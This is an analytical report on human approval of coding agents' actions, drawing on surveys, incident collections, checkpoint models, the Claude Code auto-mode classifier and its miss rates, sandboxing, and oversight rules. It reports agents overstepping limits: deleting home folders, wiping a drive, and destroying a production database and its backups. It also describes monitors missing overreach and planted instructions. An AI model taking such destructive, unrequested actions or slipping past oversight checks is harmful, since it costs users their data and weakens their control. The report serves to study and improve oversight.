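Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%). The share for running destructive or privileged commands was in between.

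Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If 67% is right for the others, the figure for careful code reviewers could be between about 45% and 74%.

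Developers who review code carefully might not take the same care with approval requests. Changed code stays on the screen as a list of altered lines, and a developer can come back to it later. Wu and colleagues point out that to answer an approval request, developers must predict an action's effect before it happens, often in the middle of other work, and that the effect may never appear in the code. For example, a developer who reads every changed line won't see that the agent also read a password file.

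For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, developers who inspected lists of changed lines approved requests without close review less often than other developers did. They may be used to looking for something concrete before they agree, or they may be more conscientious. Wu and colleagues tested 76 pairings of a review habit with a type of action and found six reliable links. Five linked the habit to more care, but developers who consulted documentation were less careful with requests to read secrets.

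The answers also cast doubt on how selective people are. If developers saved their care for dangerous actions, the shares for the seven action types should differ a lot, but they range only from 21% to 36%. The bigger differences seem to be between people. If each developer's answers for the seven types were unrelated, at least 81% of developers would have named one or more types, even if every type had the lowest share of 21%. Only 64% did, so developers who are careless about one type of action tend to be careless about others.

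This fits Yan's experiment, in which people asked to approve each action let through a permanent deletion as often as a $12 purchase. It is also consistent with Salerno and colleagues' finding that 76.6% said they look harder at writes, deletions and privileged commands, because a person can look harder at a deletion than at a file listing and still not look closely.

Approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer may already know, for example, that the files an agent wants to delete are temporary. Wu and colleagues did not ask about standing rules, so they don't know which requests their respondents still saw.

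Developers who knew about the risks of agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Experienced users may both hear about more problems and know better which requests are harmless. Some respondents may also tick more boxes than others regardless of the question, which would produce the same pattern.

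Neither survey drew a random sample. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, social media and Reddit communities, including some devoted to AI agents. These volunteers may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users. Wu and colleagues offered $6 and kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 for being completed in under 13 minutes, which was a sensible way to exclude bots and careless answers. But people who rush through surveys may also rush through approval requests, so the sample may underrepresent them.

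### Reports of damaged and exposed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report faults to software makers, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The paper excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

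The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. They found that problems with user review had contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request had not told the user enough. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111. People who learn little from approval requests have a reason to switch them off, which could explain the overlap.

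The researchers also blamed the model in 168 reports and the surrounding software in 218. One accident can have all three causes, for example when the agent picks the wrong folder, a filter fails to recognise the command as a deletion, and the user has turned off the prompts.

These figures don't measure how often auto-approve leads to damage, which would require knowing how many sessions ran with it and how many of those went wrong. The 80 reports make up 28% of the collection, and Anthropic has reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. The similarity of these two shares doesn't show that sessions without checks are about as safe as others, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, a session without checks may contain many more actions, and people may be reluctant to publicise a loss that their own settings allowed.

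The source of the reports also affects which causes appear in them. People who write to a software maker are more likely to describe a filter that failed or a prompt that hid something than to say they did not read the prompt. User review may therefore have contributed in more than 105 of the 290 cases.

The researchers classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as attacks that somebody had shown to work, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The last group matters for the 31 uninformative prompts because some of them may have annoyed people without harming them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, also separates harm that happened from harm that researchers showed to be possible.

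Collections of incident reports rarely include damage that nobody notices. Where it was clear whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% had noticed at once. In another 8% of cases, the affected user never found out, and these are on record only because security researchers described them. The reports therefore probably understate how common secretly copied passwords are relative to deleted folders.

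### What people watch for and what got through

Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a working attack, 44% involved agents writing to files (usually overwriting something valuable), 39% involved deletions, and 17% involved leaked secrets. People focus on the right kinds of action. They say they look hardest at writes and deletions, and 61.7% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would never let an agent see sensitive data.

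But in most of the reports that involved user review, the agent didn't have to ask for approval. One user clicked "allow always" during a routine software installation by Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and the agent later deleted the documents and downloads in their home folder. Looking harder at deletions would not have helped, because the user had already given permission during the installation. People who choose "ask" as a standing rule avoid this, provided they read what they are asked to approve.

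Other approval requests left out the part that should have worried the user. A Codex user reported that the approval prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands. A quarter of Salerno and colleagues' respondents focus on the command or title, and anyone doing so here would have read everything on the screen and still missed the remaining commands.

Nearly two thirds of respondents look more closely at a request they did not expect. But a user who has asked for a clean-up is likely to expect deletions. One agent that was supposed to clear a project's cache wiped an entire drive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the command line reads "~" as shorthand for that folder. To catch these errors, a reviewer would have had to check each command's target and, in the second case, know what "~" means. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026)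 examined 547 failures reported on GitHub and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks, not through deliberate misuse.

Some users approved harmful actions even though the danger was visible. One user lost configuration files after repeatedly letting Claude run "rm -rf", which deletes folders without asking for confirmation. The user said they had approved the command each time without reading the prompt. Three quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they check this kind of request more carefully.

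In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using a coding agent to move the site's infrastructure. The agent ran "terraform destroy", which removes cloud resources, and deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells incident-management software, reports that Grigorev had approved the command and that he does not blame the agent for running it. He had also been using a mode that skips permission checks.

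The word "destroy" in a Terraform command is a clear warning, but which resources the command destroys depends on a separate file in which Terraform records what it manages, and the agent was working with an outdated copy. Rootly describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. After such a chain, a destructive command can look like the next step in the plan, so neither its wording nor its timing stands out.

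Incident reports rarely describe approval requests that prevented harm. In the one exception among the 290 reports, a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the permission prompt stopped the deletion. Most people who refuse a bad command have no reason to write about it, so the reports can't show how many deletions reviewers prevent for each one they let through.

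Grigorev got his data back a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff could reach but the agent could not. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two other production databases that agents deleted, at SaaStr in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026. In all three cases, instructions to the agent failed to prevent the deletion, and the data survived where the agent could not reach it. After the PocketOS deletion, the company that hosted the database changed its system so that deletions take effect after a delay.

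## Tests of ways to reduce or reshape approvals

A delay on deletions protects data even when nobody reads the request. Other remedies are also meant to rely less on reviewers' attention or to use it better. Software can request approval at better moments, a model can answer most requests, a sandbox can make many of them unnecessary, and an organisation can change how reviewers work. Each remedy shifts effort or risk elsewhere, and researchers have tested only some of them with agents.

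### Fewer checks at better moments

*When Should Users Check?* began with eight people who each supervised agents through five tasks, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Nearly all of them checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the start to find the first wrong one, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

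The paper turns this cycle into a model that places checkpoints so as to minimise total time. A checkpoint is a pause in which the user reviews what the agent has done since the last one, so it comes after the actions, whereas an approval request comes before. The model needs four inputs for each step: the chance that the agent gets it right, the time to confirm the work at a checkpoint there, the time to inspect the step when looking for an error, and the time to redo it. It assumes that one error spoils every later step. For a stretch of work that ends in a checkpoint, the expected time is

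time to confirm + sum over all steps of [chance that the first error is in this step × (time to inspect the steps up to it + time to redo everything from it to the checkpoint)].

The model works backwards from the end of the task and compares all possible positions for each checkpoint. It accounts for new errors in the redone steps but leaves out the time the user takes to explain a correction, since every error needs an explanation wherever the checkpoints are.

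Suppose an agent has four steps. It gets the second one right 70% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 30. For simplicity, also suppose the agent gets everything right the second time.

There is a 28.5% chance that the first error is in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, inspecting two steps takes 10 seconds and redoing three takes 90, which adds 28.5 seconds on average. With a checkpoint after step 2, correcting this error takes 40 seconds, which adds 11.4 seconds on average. The table gives the totals for all errors and confirmations.

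| Where the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 49 seconds |
| After step 1 and at the end | 54 seconds |
| After step 2 and at the end | 40 seconds |
| After step 3 and at the end | 48 seconds |
| After every step | 56 seconds |

The best place for a checkpoint is directly after the unreliable step. A checkpoint after step 1 takes more time than it saves, because there is rarely an error to find.

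In the experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. They took 13.5% less time with the checkpoints, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265. They confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

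The time saved depended on where the agent made its error. Tasks with early errors took about 29% less time and tasks with errors in the middle took 2% less, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. All the trials in this comparison seem to have contained an error. Based on the model's accuracy figures, the agent would finish about a third of these tasks without an error, and extra checkpoints would only slow those tasks down. The average saving in real use would therefore probably be smaller.

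The experiment did not compare the schedule with per-action approval or with simpler schedules. The paper compares the schedule with random checkpoints in simulation, using 5,000 runs for each setting. When the number of checkpoints was right, random positions did almost as well as the model's. So if all steps are about equally reliable, the number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact position.

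The model assumes that a user who stops at a checkpoint always notices an error. Participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials with the first eight people, and most of the experiments described earlier found far higher miss rates. The assumption matters more if the software updates its accuracy estimates as it goes, as the paper suggests. Every missed error would then count as a success, so the software would prompt the user less often.

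A larger limitation is that the model counts only time. If step 3 in the example emails a spreadsheet to the wrong person, a check at the end finds the mistake too late. This problem gets worse as agents improve, because the model places fewer checkpoints. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed one after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. An agent that reliable can still make a mistake that nobody can undo. The paper proposes future work on mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. To prevent harm, such a checkpoint would have to come before the action, which would make it an approval request again.

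### A model that answers in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode lets through file reads and searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Its fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

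The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations, which human reviewers usually see, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the content because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. Adding this material made the classifier worse at recognising overreach. A version given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

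Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real overreach actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it should not go.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 850, and both stages together would block 40. The classifier therefore also has an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, although Anthropic sets the balance in advance and fatigue does not affect it. If 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, as in the earlier illustration, and the classifier misses them at the same rate as the real overreach actions, adding the second stage avoids about 806 wrong blocks and lets about five more harmful actions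 through. That is roughly 155 wrong blocks avoided for each additional miss.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong block does. It usually leads to one retry, because the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. If a retry takes half a minute, 155 of them take about 78 minutes, which is less harm than many overreach actions cause. But frequent blocks also interrupt the user, because auto mode stops and asks after 20 blocks in a session. Wrong blocks would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

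The test set has only 52 real overreach actions. The classifier missed nine of them (17%), but with so few actions the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be about three and a half actions, so it can't be a simple count, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching. The figures are Anthropic's own, for a version that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model, and later versions may do better or worse.

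The classifier's 17% is not directly comparable with the 86% of planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers let through, or with the 40% of overreach actions that people in Yan's experiment approved one by one, because these people judged different actions under different conditions. Yan's participants may sometimes have wanted the extra action, whereas the classifier's test contained only actions that someone had already objected to. A fair comparison would give the classifier and the reviewers the same actions, in the same proportions, with the same record of what the user had asked for.

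Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. It calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Careful reviewers seem to be a minority of users, but a team that looks after a production database may well have some. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's configuration for health data under the US privacy law HIPAA starts in Manual mode.

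### Limits that need no decision

A sandbox takes some decisions away from both people and classifiers. In Claude Code, it defines which folders and network addresses the agent can use (InfoQ, 2025). The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent asks for approval only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the sandbox as a way to make Claude Code more secure and more autonomous. In the company's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. With that reduction, a developer who had 300 requests a day would have 48, and could spend a minute on each in less than an hour.

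The 84% figure measures interruptions, not harm, and a sandbox doesn't block harmful actions within its limits. An agent can still write faulty code, overwrite a day's unsaved changes in the project folder, or send data to a permitted address. File and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can read login keys and reach any address could send the keys out, and one that can change any file could weaken the network limits.

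The branch deletion from Anthropic's log could get through an ordinary sandbox, because an agent that works on shared code needs access to the server. But in the web version of Claude Code, the user's login details stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks which branch an operation affects before the operation reaches the server. If that program refused to delete branches the agent hadn't created, the deletion would fail even if the user had approved the request without reading it.

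Such limits take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that tasks which need the network or the wider machine break the isolation. If the limits are too tight, ordinary commands fail and the agent asks to run them outside the sandbox, as Codex did in the file-damage tests. The reviewer must then approve or reject commands again, with little information in the request about their effects.

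The limits can also have gaps, because a fixed rule is reliable only for the cases its designers thought of. Anthropic prefers them to classifiers for capping the possible damage, since any probabilistic defence will miss something, but it reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened in this part of its systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts and along permitted network routes, which led the company to change its designs.

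Making actions reversible reduces the loss from an error, not the chance of one. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group in one step. In the earlier example, one action in 200 was harmful, and a one-minute check caught 60 percentage points more of the harmful actions than a glance did. If people can repair any damage in 10 minutes, the longer check saves an average of less than 2 seconds of repair time per action, so it isn't worth the extra 58 seconds.

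That holds only if somebody notices the damage while it can still be undone. Suppose that one harmful action in four goes unnoticed until the backup has expired, and that the repair then takes 40 hours. The longer check now saves about 109 seconds per action and is worthwhile again. Some actions can't really be undone. A developer can change a leaked password, but can't take back a private file that someone has copied or an email that has been sent.

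### Breaks, second reviewers and planted requests

Organisations can also change the conditions under which people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, collects many ways to do this but doesn't test them. The table shows where the evidence for five of them comes from. Only planted requests and streak audits have a direct link to data on agents, and those data show how to measure a problem but don't show that either method fixes it.

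| Measure | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Restore attention | Borrowed from experiments on keeping watch |
| Rotation and shifts | Shorten each spell of reviewing | Borrowed from experiments on keeping watch |
| A separate reviewer | Remove the reviewer's own interest in approving | Borrowed from theory; in image searches, pairs were no better at finding rare targets |
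| Planted test requests | Measure misses and keep reviewers alert | Anthropic's paid testers for measurement; image searches for alertness |
| Streak audits | Find people who approve everything | Proposed in *Habituation at the Gate* from reviews of agents' code |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that measures like these keep working as a reviewer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on that judgement at the moment of decision. The argument is most convincing for breaks, which the organisation can schedule without waiting for reviewers to notice they are tired. In the watch-keeping experiments, performance had fallen within 20 to 35 minutes, so reviewers would need a break about that often. A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of reviewing would take up a sixth of the reviewer's time, and the agents would have to wait or run unreviewed during each break. Breaks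 would probably help less where the problem is divided attention.

Rotation brings in a reviewer who has more energy but knows less about what the user asked for, which is a particular disadvantage with overreach actions. Someone who takes over halfway through the branch clean-up may not know that the user meant only the local branches. A handover note could tell them, but writing and reading it adds work. The position paper also suggests rotating people between work with and without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

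A separate reviewer should gain nothing from the agent's output. This addresses cases where the user saves time by not checking and colleagues bear the loss. However, a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If two people each independently catch 20% of harmful requests, together they catch 36%. If each relies on the other and catches only 10%, together they catch 19%, slightly less than one person who knows nobody else is checking. The organisation also has to pay for the second person's time and wait for the review.

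Planted requests let an organisation count misses directly. The position paper proposes responding to a miss with a break, rotation or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence, and even ten planted requests give only a rough measure. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, a reviewer who normally catches 80% will fail about 12% of the time, and one who normally catches only 50% will pass about 17% of the time. At one planted request a day, a ten-request test takes two working weeks.

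Planting actions more often gives a quicker answer and, if reviewers behave like people in the image searches, may make them more willing to refuse. They would then catch more harmful actions but also interrupt more harmless work. The software must never run a planted action, even if the reviewer approves it.

Streak audits have a more basic problem, because a careful reviewer of a good agent has little to refuse. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who handles 300 requests a day will approve all of them on about one day in five. An audit would have to check a sample of the approved actions to find out whether the approvals were correct. This is worth doing occasionally, but it takes a competent person's time.

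*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If a company tracks seconds per request, some reviewers will leave the request open while they do something else. The paper proposes checking whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise, which is harder to fake by waiting. It also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

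Another proposal has reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. For the clean-up, the user would list the branches they consider old and then compare this list with the agent's. This makes it harder for them to accept a plausible answer without thinking, but it also requires them to do part of the agent's work, so it would suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones. Early evidence cited in the paper suggests that people like a system less when it makes them rely on it less.

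### The Singapore Consensus and Article 14

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies. Its companion report on agents says that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can't approve each one. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, which organisations should choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between these points, people could monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help oversee it.

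The companion report says that per-action oversight is already showing strain. It relies mainly on industry reports, including statements by Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue and Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. These companies sell AI products and have an interest in fewer interruptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if it had come from separate tests, though the problem of time is real.

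The Consensus doesn't reject approval requests. Its companion report cites a framework from Singapore's government that asks organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's actions. The four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. The framework also says that organisations can relax approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Calibrating trust in this way requires a record of errors that doesn't depend on reviewers having noticed them.

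Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it does not cover every coding agent. It requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

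These requirements describe what overseers must be able to do, not how many actions they must approve. An approval box alone would not meet them. A reviewer who sees only a script's name can refuse to run it but can't interpret what it would do. Someone who never approves individual actions might still oversee a system effectively if they can follow its work and stop it in time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. A company could give its reviewers the information and stop button the Act calls for, then send them more requests than they have time to read.

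### The case for asking before the action

Unlike audits, interruptions and later checkpoints, approval before an action takes place before any harm has happened. This matters little for reversible actions, but for a payment, a public message or the deletion of the only copy of a file, approval may be the last chance to prevent the loss.

Such actions also seem to be rare enough for people to check them properly. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, 300 requests a day would include two or three irreversible actions, and five minutes on each would take about 12 minutes in total. Reviewers would also have less opportunity to form a habit of accepting them. But this only works if the software can recognise these actions, including those inside scripts, and show the reviewer what they would do.

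A person can add protection even if a classifier checks the same actions. If the classifier misses one harmful action in six and the person catches half of those misses, together they miss one in twelve. The person need not be better than the classifier overall, but must catch problems it misses. For example, they may know that a colleague is still using a branch even though nobody has said so in the session. The benefit largely disappears if the person assumes that anything the classifier passed is safe.

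The other argument for approval is accountability. When a person approves a deletion, the organisation knows who decided, when, and under what authority. With auto-approve, a developer may have chosen the setting months earlier, an employer may have made it the default, and a software company may have written the classifier's rules, so each can blame the others after a loss. When a person has approved the deletion, the colleague who lost their work has someone to ask. Being accountable also gives the reviewer a reason to check the action before agreeing.

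That reason is fair only if the reviewer could have prevented the harm by looking. If a request hid the relevant part of a command, or arrived among hundreds that the reviewer had no time to read, their name on the approval shows only who clicked, not who could have prevented the harm. The log should therefore record what the reviewer saw as well as what they decided. For the branch deletion, the request would have to name every branch and show who had last worked on it, and the log would have to keep that list.
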